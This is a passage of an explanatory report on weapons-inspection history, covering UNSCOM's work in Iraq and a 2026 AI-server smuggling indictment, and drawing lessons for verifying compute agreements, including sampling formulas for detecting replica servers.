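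The ministry's own orders also contradicted the story. It had kept buying small packages through its usual channel, including a few kilograms of two media only months after the import agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. UNSCOM also had information that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, which made the explanation of a single mistake in 1988 harder to believe.

The calculation showed that Iraq's explanation was false, but not what had happened to the 17 tonnes or whether any of it had gone to Al Hakam. For that, UNSCOM needed other evidence as well. The imported media were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq admitted researching for the military. The same import agency had bought machines that could fill weapons with bacteria, and a supplier confirmed that the agency had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax.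 Al Hakam had the features of a plant designed for dangerous organisms. The April report concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought such items for biological weapons and used some of them.

In March 1995, at least two members of the Security Council were starting to press for an end to trade sanctions on Iraq. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a 1996 account, the evidence on growth media convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

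### The July admission and the August defection

Iraq still denied everything in April and May. At the end of May, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if it saw progress towards lifting sanctions. UNSCOM reported in June that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. A later UNSCOM briefing, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls this an implicit deal.

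On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted in a short oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It denied putting them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August.

Three days later Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for much of their history, left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Iraq invited Ekéus back and blamed Kamel for hiding information from UNSCOM and even from other Iraqi leaders. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration it had made less than two weeks earlier. It now admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and working with more agents at more sites than it had declared. Iraq made these admissions before Ekéus met Kamel in Jordan on his way home, and may have been trying to confess before Kamel could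 reveal the same facts.

On 20 August Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at Haidar, a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and weapon components. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. Those on biological weapons appeared to be only a fraction of what the biological programme had generated, and UNSCOM kept searching for the rest.

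Iraq also admitted in 1995 that it had developed the protein business to hide the weapons programme and save the plant from destruction. Al Hakam stopped all work that December at UNSCOM's request. Iraq destroyed the plant under UN supervision in June or July 1996 (UNMOVIC gives both months).

### Who deserves the credit

Inspectors had assembled the growth-media evidence by April, and Iraq admitted to making biological agents at Al Hakam more than a month before Kamel left, so his defection can't explain that admission. Stanford University Press, describing its book *Germ Gambits*, credits a small corps of inspectors with a "spectacular verification feat" in 1995, though governments helped them by supplying sales records. The evidence made a blanket denial hard to sustain, but Iraq also expected to gain from settling the last big dispute, and the prospect of sanctions relief probably affected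 when it confessed.

The defection led Iraq to disclose what it had withheld in July, above all the filled bombs and warheads. It also showed how much UNSCOM had missed in other fields. UNSCOM wrote in its 1999 report that Iraq had very substantially misled it for four years, and that it had to revise positive conclusions it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Even with the fuller disclosures, UNSCOM still thought in 1999 that it could not draw up a balance for the biological programme, because it had no firm figures for either side. Years later, a former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kg of the media Iraq had declared "lost" was used to make anthrax that Iraq never declared.

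### Testing a stated purpose

When equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses, inspectors can check whether its inputs and outputs fit the stated purpose. The imports of growth media did not fit their stated purpose, and Al Hakam's products did not fit theirs much better.

The plant made about 20 tonnes of protein from brewery waste between 1992 and 1994. Rihab Taha, its director, estimated that Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, of which the large fermenter she planned would have supplied about 500. Farmers complained that they had to apply the pesticide by hand, one plant at a time. In tests in July 1995, three batches killed fewer than a quarter of the insect larvae. Laboratories working for UNSCOM found that nearly all the bacteria they examined lacked the gene for the insect poison.

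Poor output is weaker evidence than an impossible purchase, because real civilian factories can also perform badly. UNMOVIC points out that the bacteria could have lost the gene during production. Sanctions had also left the plant short of spare parts and brewery waste. Inspectors had reason to wonder why anyone kept expanding a failing factory, but bad management could have been the reason.

Compute accounting would apply a similar test to AI chips, but inspectors would lack some of UNSCOM's advantages. Growth media are used up, so inspectors can roughly estimate from purchases how much the buyer grew. A chip can run for years, and its invoice shows only how much its owner could compute. The media also came in types and drum sizes that suited some uses better than others, whereas training and inference can use the same chips and electricity. UNSCOM could reliably estimate legitimate demand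 because hospitals need little growth medium and their needs change slowly, but a company with a popular model might legitimately need a vast amount of inference, and twice as much a few months later. UNSCOM could also check Iraq's account against foreign sales records, whereas the host would normally control a data centre's logs.

Evidence from a site's design applies better to data centres. If a host declared that a cluster served small models but had bought the fast network of a large training cluster, it would have to explain the purchase, as Iraq had to explain its air filters. It might have a good explanation, such as plans for a permitted training run later.

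A host can also adjust its declaration to match inspectors' estimates if it already knows them. When Iraq drafted its new declaration in July 1995, UNSCOM had already published how much growth media was unaccounted for. Inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had chosen its figures for agent production and media use to account for that amount. An AI inspectorate could make this harder by collecting the host's declaration before disclosing any of its own estimates.

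## Iraq from 1994 to 1998: tracking the inspectors and clearing sites before they arrived

While some UNSCOM inspectors were still questioning Iraq about growth media, others were setting up a permanent system to monitor its factories. The Security Council had approved a monitoring plan in October 1991, but Iraq refused to acknowledge it until November 1993. Experts surveyed the sites during 1994, and that August UNSCOM opened a monitoring centre in Baghdad as a base for resident inspectors. Their job was to catch new violations, mostly at sites Iraq had declared. They worked there for more than four years, long enough for Iraq to learn their habits.

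### The monitoring system

UNSCOM eventually listed more than 300 sites, from missile factories to breweries. It wrote a protocol for each, setting out how often inspectors should visit, what they should check, whether cameras or sensors would help and what Iraq had to report. Iraq filed declarations for most of the sites every six months. The missile declarations alone ran to about 1,000 pages each time.

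Iraq could legally build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and the same machines could make parts for longer-range ones. AI chips would pose a similar dual-use problem. Inspectors could not watch every activity, so UNSCOM chose about 50 check points, which were production stages that critical parts had to pass through before final assembly. One was the machine that shaped combustion chambers for liquid-fuel engines. By counting parts there, inspectors could estimate how many missiles Iraq was able to build and notice if parts went missing. UNSCOM kept most check points under constant camera surveillance and had 74 cameras at 15 missile sites. A data centre might have check points too. A large training run sends heavy traffic between groups of chips, so inspectors could monitor the links between groups instead of every chip.

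Inspectors also attached tamper-proof tags to equipment, including 833 items at chemical sites and 1,334 at biological ones. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged chemical equipment, and UNSCOM sometimes refused permission. Other instruments sampled the air at chemical plants or recorded how much power a site used.

Tags worked even when Iraq had plenty of warning. Iraq's armed forces held several thousand permitted missiles, and UNSCOM wanted to be sure that nobody had modified them to fly further. To respect Iraq's security concerns, it sent at most three teams a year, each of which checked up to 10 per cent of the tagged missiles. Iraq received the list of missiles ten days ahead and chose where to present them. But a broken tag would reveal tampering whenever it had happened, so Iraq could not hide a modification by undoing it in those ten days. The checks were slow, covering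 at most 30 per cent of the missiles a year, and UNSCOM accepted that it might need up to three years to discover a few modified ones. It never found any among the tagged missiles.

The tags did not help with missiles that UNSCOM had left untagged. In 1994 it exempted the SA-2, an air-defence missile, again because of Iraq's security concerns. After August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had secretly worked on converting SA-2s to hit ground targets, and UNSCOM tagged them the following year.

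The whole operation, including the investigation of Iraq's old weapons, employed more than 200 long-term staff and about 700 visiting experts a year. It cost around $35 million a year, excluding aircraft and other help that governments provided free. The resident teams were small. Five to seven missile inspectors carried out about 350 inspections a year, most of them without notice, and eight to ten biologists covered more than 250 sites. Many inspectors stayed only three months, and those on the chemical team spent about two of those months learning the job. UNSCOM thought that future monitoring would need over 350 staff and more than $75 million a year, not counting surveillance aircraft.

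UNSCOM had designed all this on the assumption that Iraq would cooperate and would already have disclosed its past programmes, so it chose the least intrusive methods it could. For example, the missile inspectors did not regularly search documents or computers on their unannounced visits.

### How Iraq knew where the inspectors were going

In a no-notice inspection, the host is not supposed to know which site the inspectors will visit until they arrive. UNSCOM had the right to conduct them anywhere in Iraq. By 1999 it believed that Iraq had worked out many of the times and places in advance, and in many cases had eliminated the risk that inspectors would find anything. It wrote that an effective system could have no "sanctuaries in time", meaning periods when a host can be confident that no inspectors will come.

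Iraq got much of its warning of inspections from the inspectors' travel. All the resident teams worked from Baghdad, and Iraq let UNSCOM's transport aircraft land at only one air base, about 80 miles from the city.

| Type of visit | Warning Iraq could get | Source of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| By road to a site in central Iraq | 2 to 3 hours | The drive from Baghdad |
| By road to a site in the north or south | 5 to 6 hours | The drive from Baghdad |
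| By helicopter | About 12 hours | UNSCOM had to tell Iraq which area the helicopter would fly over |
| Check of tagged missiles | 10 days | UNSCOM sent a list of the missiles |

The driving times are upper limits on the warning Iraq had, since Iraqis who saw a team leave still had to guess where it was going. They could often narrow this down. A team driving north had only some 30 chemical sites ahead of it, and a team of biologists was unlikely to be visiting a missile factory. Iraqi officials also escorted the inspectors. Surprise was hardest to achieve by helicopter, especially at isolated sites, because the area declared for the flight might contain only one place worth inspecting.

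The inspectors' routine also helped Iraq. The chemical team needed about two months to visit all its listed sites, so after one visit, managers could probably expect a few weeks without another unless the inspectors deliberately returned early. In 1998 several sources told UNSCOM that the Special Security Organization, an agency close to Saddam Hussein, played a key role in tracking the inspectors.

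A few hours' warning was enough to hide some violations but not others. UNSCOM judged that staff at a missile site, even one it inspected regularly, could remove all evidence of design work or a small prototype before a team arrived. Larger-scale production left more evidence and took longer to clear away, so inspectors had a fair chance of detecting it over time.

### What the inspectors found when they arrived

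By 1997 inspectors searching for hidden weapons and documents regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers purged. In June that year Iraqis removed material from sites during inspections. In August and September, when UNSCOM inspected sites linked to chemical and biological weapons, convoys set off in response, much as trucks had fled the camp in 1991.

Iraq could hide equipment by moving it between sites instead of keeping it in one place. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq had removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It kept them in shipping containers and moved them repeatedly between sites in Baghdad until 1996, so inspectors could have searched every one of those sites and still missed them.

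Iraq found it harder to keep its paper records consistent. Iraqi sites sent their declarations to inspectors through a government office, the National Monitoring Directorate. When biological inspectors compared the Directorate's versions with the originals at the sites, they repeatedly found differences. An AI inspectorate could likewise compare a host's official declaration with the records the host's engineers use every day, if it collected both before anyone altered them to match.

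Iraq could also interfere with the cameras. On 29 October 1997 it announced that Americans could no longer take part in inspections, and monitoring visits stopped until 22 November. During this gap, according to the UN Special Commission's half-yearly *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), Iraqis moved significant pieces of equipment out of view of the cameras, and somebody tampered with the monitoring equipment. When the inspectors came back, they found that someone had cut the power cables to the cameras at one site, which the Directorate blamed on a psychopath.

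UNSCOM asked what had happened to the missing equipment, and Iraq replied that UNSCOM did not need to know. After several inspections, UNSCOM reported no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for weapons. But three weeks of camera footage were missing, and inspectors had little other evidence of what had happened in that time. A data centre could complete a substantial part of a training run in three weeks.

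### What UNSCOM tried

After Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 exposed how much Iraq had hidden, UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself. Its investigators wanted to know who gave the orders, who supplied the trucks and where the trucks went, because finding the people involved might lead them to the hidden material.

#### Aerial photographs

The American U-2 could stay up for about 12 hours and flew too high for people on the ground to tell which site it was photographing. In June 1996, while Iraq was refusing to let inspectors into several sites, the U-2 photographed vehicles moving at nearby bases of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime. Photographs also cast doubt on Iraq's handover of documents at the Haidar chicken farm in 1995, because they showed that someone had removed several shipping containers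 from the farm shortly before Iraqi officials took inspectors there.

UNSCOM could not take aerial photographs at night, and a photograph of a truck leaving a base does not show what the truck is carrying.

#### Watching how Iraq reacted

UNSCOM came to expect Iraq to block searches before they reached anything forbidden. The searches could still be useful because investigators could study Iraq's reactions. While a team arrived at one site and aircraft watched others, investigators noted which units moved, where delays occurred and how Iraq's explanations changed. They used these observations to build a model of the organisations involved.

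UNSCOM learned a good deal from the method about how Iraq responded to inspections, but found no hidden missiles or warheads with it. Each confrontation it led to also made the Security Council less patient.

#### Interviews and documents

UNSCOM found it useful to interview people who had taken part in known acts of concealment, even when Iraq had coached them heavily. The manager of the Haidar farm, for example, told inspectors that Special Security officers had seized the farm about ten days before Iraq handed over the documents. This was hard to reconcile with Iraq's claim that Kamel had been hiding the documents on his own.

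Iraq officially maintained that the state had ended its concealment in late 1991 and that only Kamel had continued, without authority, until 1995. In March 1998 inspectors found Iraqi documents from 1993 about removing, destroying and safeguarding papers on forbidden missile work. The UN Special Commission concluded that the 1993 documents recorded a systematic effort by the state.

In July 1998, inspectors also found a document at the headquarters of the Iraqi air force on the use of chemical weapons in the war with Iran. It suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so UNSCOM had to ask what had happened to the bombs that Iraq may not have used. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector, but team members had already noted some of the figures. Iraq did not give it to UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, until late 2002.

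#### Import monitoring

Iraq could clear a site in hours, but foreign sellers still had records of the equipment they had supplied. From 1996, Iraq and the exporting countries both had to notify the UN of sales of listed items, so inspectors could compare the two accounts and check that the goods had reached the declared user. Inspectors had the right to destroy any undeclared item they found that Iraq could not adequately explain.

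Even before this system began, UNSCOM had studied how Iraq's intelligence service bought equipment through front companies in the 1980s and looked for signs that it was still doing so. In 1995 it caught Iraq importing gyroscopes for long-range missiles. This was evidence of a banned activity, and finding it did not depend on a surprise inspection. But UNSCOM admitted that it could not count on detecting unreported imports that Iraq stored or used at an unlisted site. Sanctions also kept legitimate trade low. In the six months to April 1998, the UN received notice of only about 50 intended exports to Iraq, and UNSCOM expected to need far more staff if sanctions ended.

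#### Regional bases

To shorten the warning, UNSCOM proposed bases in Mosul, in the north, and Basra, in the south, but never opened them. From these and Baghdad, inspectors could have reached almost every listed site within two hours. The bases would have made it harder to empty a workshop in a distant city, but two hours is still plenty of time to wipe a computer.

### Iraq's objections and the rules for sensitive sites

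In June 1998, Iraq's delegation argued to the Security Council that UNSCOM had started with a theory of concealment and then treated every failure to find weapons as further evidence for it (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*). The delegation complained that inspectors had followed tips from foreign intelligence services into ministries, military bases, farms, a church and a monastery, and had found nothing. It also said the searches offended Iraq's dignity, threatened its security and produced crises that the United States could use to justify military strikes.

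Iraq also accused UNSCOM of changing its requirements. In June 1995 UNSCOM had reported that the remaining questions about missiles and chemical weapons were too small to affect its overall assessment. Three years later it was raising new ones about propellant, conventional warheads and production tools. Iraq wanted a finite list of questions that would close the matter once it had answered them all. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq might then answer only those questions and withhold whatever UNSCOM did not know to ask about.

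UNSCOM's change of mind after 1995 was reasonable, since Kamel's defection had shown that its earlier confidence was misplaced. Iraq's delegation also overstated its record when it said that inspectors had found no proscribed weapon or component since 1991, because this left out the gyroscopes. But Iraq had a fair complaint that the inspections had no clear end. A host that cannot tell what would settle an inquiry has less reason to cooperate with it. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by setting the standard of proof in advance, while still letting inspectors keep their evidence confidential.

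The dispute over security led to special rules for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. Rolf Ekéus, still UNSCOM's chairman, and Tariq Aziz agreed to them on 22 June 1996, after the standoffs that month. Iraq had to let inspectors in immediately, stop traffic in and out, and freeze the movement of people inside. The rules were meant to protect Iraq's secrets without giving it time to remove evidence, but Iraq often broke them. During an inspection on 22 December 1997, it met none of the three requirements.

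Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, told Iraq and the Security Council that the original procedures did not work. He expanded them in talks with Aziz that December. When inspectors used the new version in March 1998, Iraq let them into every site they chose, including the Ministry of Defence. Iraq had just come close to war over access and had promised the UN secretary-general that it would cooperate, so the same procedures might have failed in a worse political climate.

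That crisis had been about presidential sites, which Aziz said nobody could inspect under any circumstances. On 23 February 1998, Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, signed a memorandum in Baghdad that allowed inspectors to enter eight of them if senior diplomats came too. A team surveyed all eight between 25 March and 4 April with full access. According to Al-Sahaf and colleagues, it took samples of soil, air and water and searched underground with radar. The survey showed that access was possible and gave later inspectors a baseline. It could reveal little about what the sites had held before, since Iraq had had months to prepare.

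### The charge of spying

UNSCOM had no spies or satellites, and the U-2 it used belonged to the United States, so it could not search for concealed weapons without intelligence from governments. Iraq called the U-2 a spy plane, and press reports in early 1999 showed that its wider suspicions of spying were partly justified.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes two American operations. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. The Washington Post then reported, citing American officials, that US technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment that sent UNSCOM's camera pictures to Baghdad. These antennas reportedly intercepted communications between Iraqi commanders and their units, and those communications had nothing to do with UNSCOM's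 mandate.

American spokesmen would not comment directly on the second report. Annan, Butler and Ekéus said they had known nothing about such an operation and worried that the charge would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

Intercepting the Iraqi security services' messages could help UNSCOM, because those services were tracking its inspectors. But the same messages might have helped an air force find Iraq's leaders. Once a government has used an inspectorate to gather this kind of military intelligence, the host has a believable reason to refuse cameras, aircraft and inspectors of certain nationalities, whether or not it is hiding weapons.

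An AI inspectorate that attached instruments to the host's computers would face the same suspicion. A device for recording chip activity might be altered to copy model weights as well. The host would want to examine the device before installing it, and the inspectorate would want to be sure the host had not altered it. Both sides would probably need to inspect the design and agree on how to seal the finished device.

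### The end of the inspections

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that the country still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. Iraq suspended cooperation with searches that month and with monitoring at the end of October. The inspectors briefly returned to work, but all of them left on 16 December, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing that night. Iraq let in no more weapons inspectors under the UN's disarmament mandate until November 2002.

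A panel of experts, most of them from UNSCOM and the IAEA, reviewed the inspectors' work. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999) concluded that the inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes. They had accounted for 817 of 819 imported long-range missiles and found no indication that Iraq had nuclear weapons. The largest gaps were in the biological programme. The panel also noted that further investigation under the existing procedures might have reached an impasse, and accepted that complete verification might be impossible.

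### Did the concealment mean that Iraq had weapons?

Scott Ritter, who had led many of the searches, resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998. A policy-forum report from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, set out his reasons and said that UNSCOM had detailed information about three hidden nuclear weapons, complete except for their cores. This information included the names of officers and the type of truck involved. According to the report, UNSCOM also believed that Iraq had five to twelve operational missiles, which it had partly dismantled in 1997 and dispersed.

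The Iraq Survey Group could search the country freely after the invasion of 2003. Charles Duelfer, who led it when it published its main report in 2004, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from some old munitions found later, and had not kept its long-range Scud-type missiles. Iraq had hidden a few smaller things. For example, the scientist who led its centrifuge project had buried parts and drawings in his garden.

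The missile accounts had therefore been a better guide than the convoys. By 1999 inspectors could not account for two imported missiles and seven made in Iraq. Even if Iraq had kept all nine, its force would have been small. The estimate of five to twelve was plausible only if Iraq had hidden most of what was still unaccounted for.

The mistake was in the weight that people gave to Iraq's behaviour. Let W mean that a host has hidden weapons and C that inspectors see it concealing something. By Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

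odds of W after seeing C = odds of W before × P(C | W) / P(C | not W)

Suppose a host with hidden weapons would behave suspiciously 90 per cent of the time and a host without them only 10 per cent. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees suspicious behaviour should be 90 per cent confident that there are weapons. If a host without weapons would behave suspiciously 70 per cent of the time, the observer should be only about 56 per cent confident. These figures are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how many other reasons a host has to hide things.

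Iraq had several possible reasons for obstructing inspectors besides hiding banned weapons. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization had helped to hide weapons equipment in 1991, but they also protected Saddam Hussein, so their vehicles might have been moving either to hide equipment or to protect him. UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq's sensitivity about these organisations was partly understandable. Officials may also have been hiding papers that would expose old lies, or smaller violations such as illegal missile imports. The Iraq Survey Group added that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, even though he wanted sanctions to end.

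Empty sites should have reduced suspicion somewhat, but they had little effect on people who believed that Iraq always moved things in time. The Washington Institute report claimed that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so any delay could make a search futile. This was possible, and the containers of glass equipment had kept moving for years. But if inspectors would find nothing whether or not the weapons existed, finding nothing could not show which was true.

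Concealment had been a better sign of weapons in the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding major programmes. Iraq kept concealing things after most of the weapons were gone, and UNSCOM had no reliable way to detect the change. A host that wipes servers before an AI inspection might be hiding a forbidden training run, a trade secret or permitted military work. An agreement should not treat the wiping alone as proof of a forbidden run, but it could still punish it as a breach of the inspection rules, without requiring anyone to prove what was on the servers.

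### What UNMOVIC changed

The UN Security Council panel recommended a more intrusive system that would combine monitoring with the search for old weapons. To avoid another spying scandal, it said the UN should employ inspectors directly where it could, and intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectorate. The panel also revived the idea of regional bases.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were employed by the UN rather than lent by their governments. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, then admitted it under threat of invasion. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, gave the inspectors two powers that UNSCOM had lacked. They could enter presidential sites on the same terms as any other site, and they could order Iraq to stop all ground and air movement in a zone around a site.

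UNMOVIC also opened a base in Mosul. In February 2003 its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. The new rules and tighter security may have helped. But an American army was also gathering on the border, and the inspections lasted less than four months, so Iraq had little time to learn the inspectors' new routine.

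UNMOVIC found its clearest violation in a programme that Iraq had declared. Inspectors had been following the Al Samoud missile since the 1990s, when Iraq gave its range as 149 kilometres. Iraq's records of later test flights showed that a newer version had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq had scrapped about 70 of them before the inspectors left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion.

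## Replica servers shown to inspectors: the US server-smuggling indictment of 2026

In a smuggling case made public in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that three men sent servers full of restricted AI chips to China and staged thousands of non-working copies for inspectors to find. Iraq, by contrast, often emptied a site before inspectors arrived, which at least gave them a reason to ask what had been there.

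A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded and sat on the board of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around chips from the American designer Nvidia. Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, as it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). By December 2026 Sun had pleaded guilty but nobody had stood trial, so most of what is publicly known about the scheme is still allegation.

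### The alleged route to China

US rules require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China, and prosecutors say the defendants never had one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and delivered them to Company-1 through Taiwan. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

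Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this as the value of the smuggled goods, but prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers in their announcement only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. The number of servers diverted is also unclear. An FBI official quoted in the announcement said "hundreds" were diverted, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas. In the version published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the same official refers to "significant quantities".

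Super Micro's export compliance staff became concerned as Company-1's orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Prosecutors also say that Chang helped Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

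An auditor could have tested the leases much as UNSCOM tested Iraq's story about growth media. A server with eight of these chips costs roughly $350,000 and draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so $2.5 billion would buy about 7,000 servers, which would need about 70 megawatts before cooling. The auditor could have asked the company for electricity bills showing that much use or, if thousands of servers were still in boxes, for an explanation of why it kept buying more.

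### What the auditors and inspectors saw

Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors claim that one of the auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*. Sun allegedly sent this auditor photographs and videos of replicas in a rented warehouse. If so, the auditor was checking images chosen by one of the people running the scheme.

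In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas at a warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in Super Micro's own boxes. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

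It is not clear where the labels came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the men took them from the real machines. The Justice Department mentions labels on the boxes and the replicas but does not give their source. If the labels were genuine, an officer who compared their serial numbers with the sales records would have found a match.

It is also unclear what the officer examined. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* notes that the indictment does not explain how a physical inspection works. The men's preparations suggest that they expected someone to look at boxes, labels and the outside of the servers. Prosecutors' announcements do not mention anyone opening a server or trying to switch one on.

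### How the scheme came to light

The Commerce Department seems to have suspected Company-1 before it saw the replicas. According to TechRadar, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Super Micro some time after the August audit that Company-1 was diverting its orders to China. A second audit followed, again with replicas, and the bureau then put a hold on Company-1's shipments. This second audit may be the December inspection. Neither TechRadar nor prosecutors in their announcements have explained how the bureau learned of the diversion.

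If TechRadar has the order of events right, the scheme failed despite the replicas, but the August audit did not expose it. In such a case, the inspectorate depends on a tip, as the IAEA did when it searched for Iraq's calutrons.

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors published stills from the footage. They have not said in their announcements who operated the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. The defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss order sizes, destinations in China and how to deceive the compliance team. Prosecutors have described these messages, so investigators presumably obtained some of them or spoke to someone who had read them.

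### The court case up to December 2026

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia* reported that Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing and that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond.

In June the court postponed Liaw's trial from 2 November to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. The lawyer argued that the company's response might include documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

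On 8 October 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate. In October 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang had still not appeared in court. In late November, Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* still listed Liaw's plea as not guilty.

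Super Micro says it was a victim. In August its independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its rules. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is conducting its own investigation, complained in November of limited cooperation from the company. Super Micro disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

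### How many servers to check

Inspectors at a large site cannot test every server, so they have to choose a sample. If a fraction f of the servers is false and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one false server is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each pick misses the false servers with probability 1 − f, so n picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false server is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

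| Share of servers that are false | 1 check | 30 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

If a small share f of the servers are replicas, inspectors need about 3/f checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The size of the site hardly affects this number unless inspectors check a large part of the total. With ten replicas among 1,000 servers, for example, they would need about 260 checks instead of 300, because they would not pick the same server twice.

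Three hundred checks would be feasible in a data centre. If each took five minutes, they would take 25 hours of work, or five hours for a team of five. At a site with 12,500 servers of eight chips each, a host that replaced 125 servers (1 per cent) with replicas could take away 1,000 chips. A host that removed only a dozen servers would probably escape detection, but it would gain fewer than a hundred chips.

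The inspectors have to choose which servers to check themselves, on the spot, because a host that knows the sample in advance can put genuine servers in those positions. In the alleged August audit, Sun chose what to photograph, so the auditor could not learn anything from the pictures about the servers Sun left out.

#### When the test cannot recognise a replica

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false server whenever they pick one. Let s be the chance that they do. Then:

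P = 1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

Prosecutors have not published the share of servers in the warehouse that were replicas (f), but they say the real ones had already gone to China, so f may have been close to 1. At f = 95 per cent, a single check with a perfect test has a 95 per cent chance of exposing the scheme. If the test consists of reading a serial number and the replicas carry the right stickers, s is zero, and P stays at zero even after 10,000 checks. On the facts alleged, a larger sample would not have fixed the weakness in the test.

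A poor test is also worse than the second formula suggests, because the formula treats each check as an independent chance to notice something wrong. If s were 5 per cent, the formula would give a 95 per cent chance of success after about 62 checks. But replicas from the same supplier probably look much alike, so an inspector fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the next 61.

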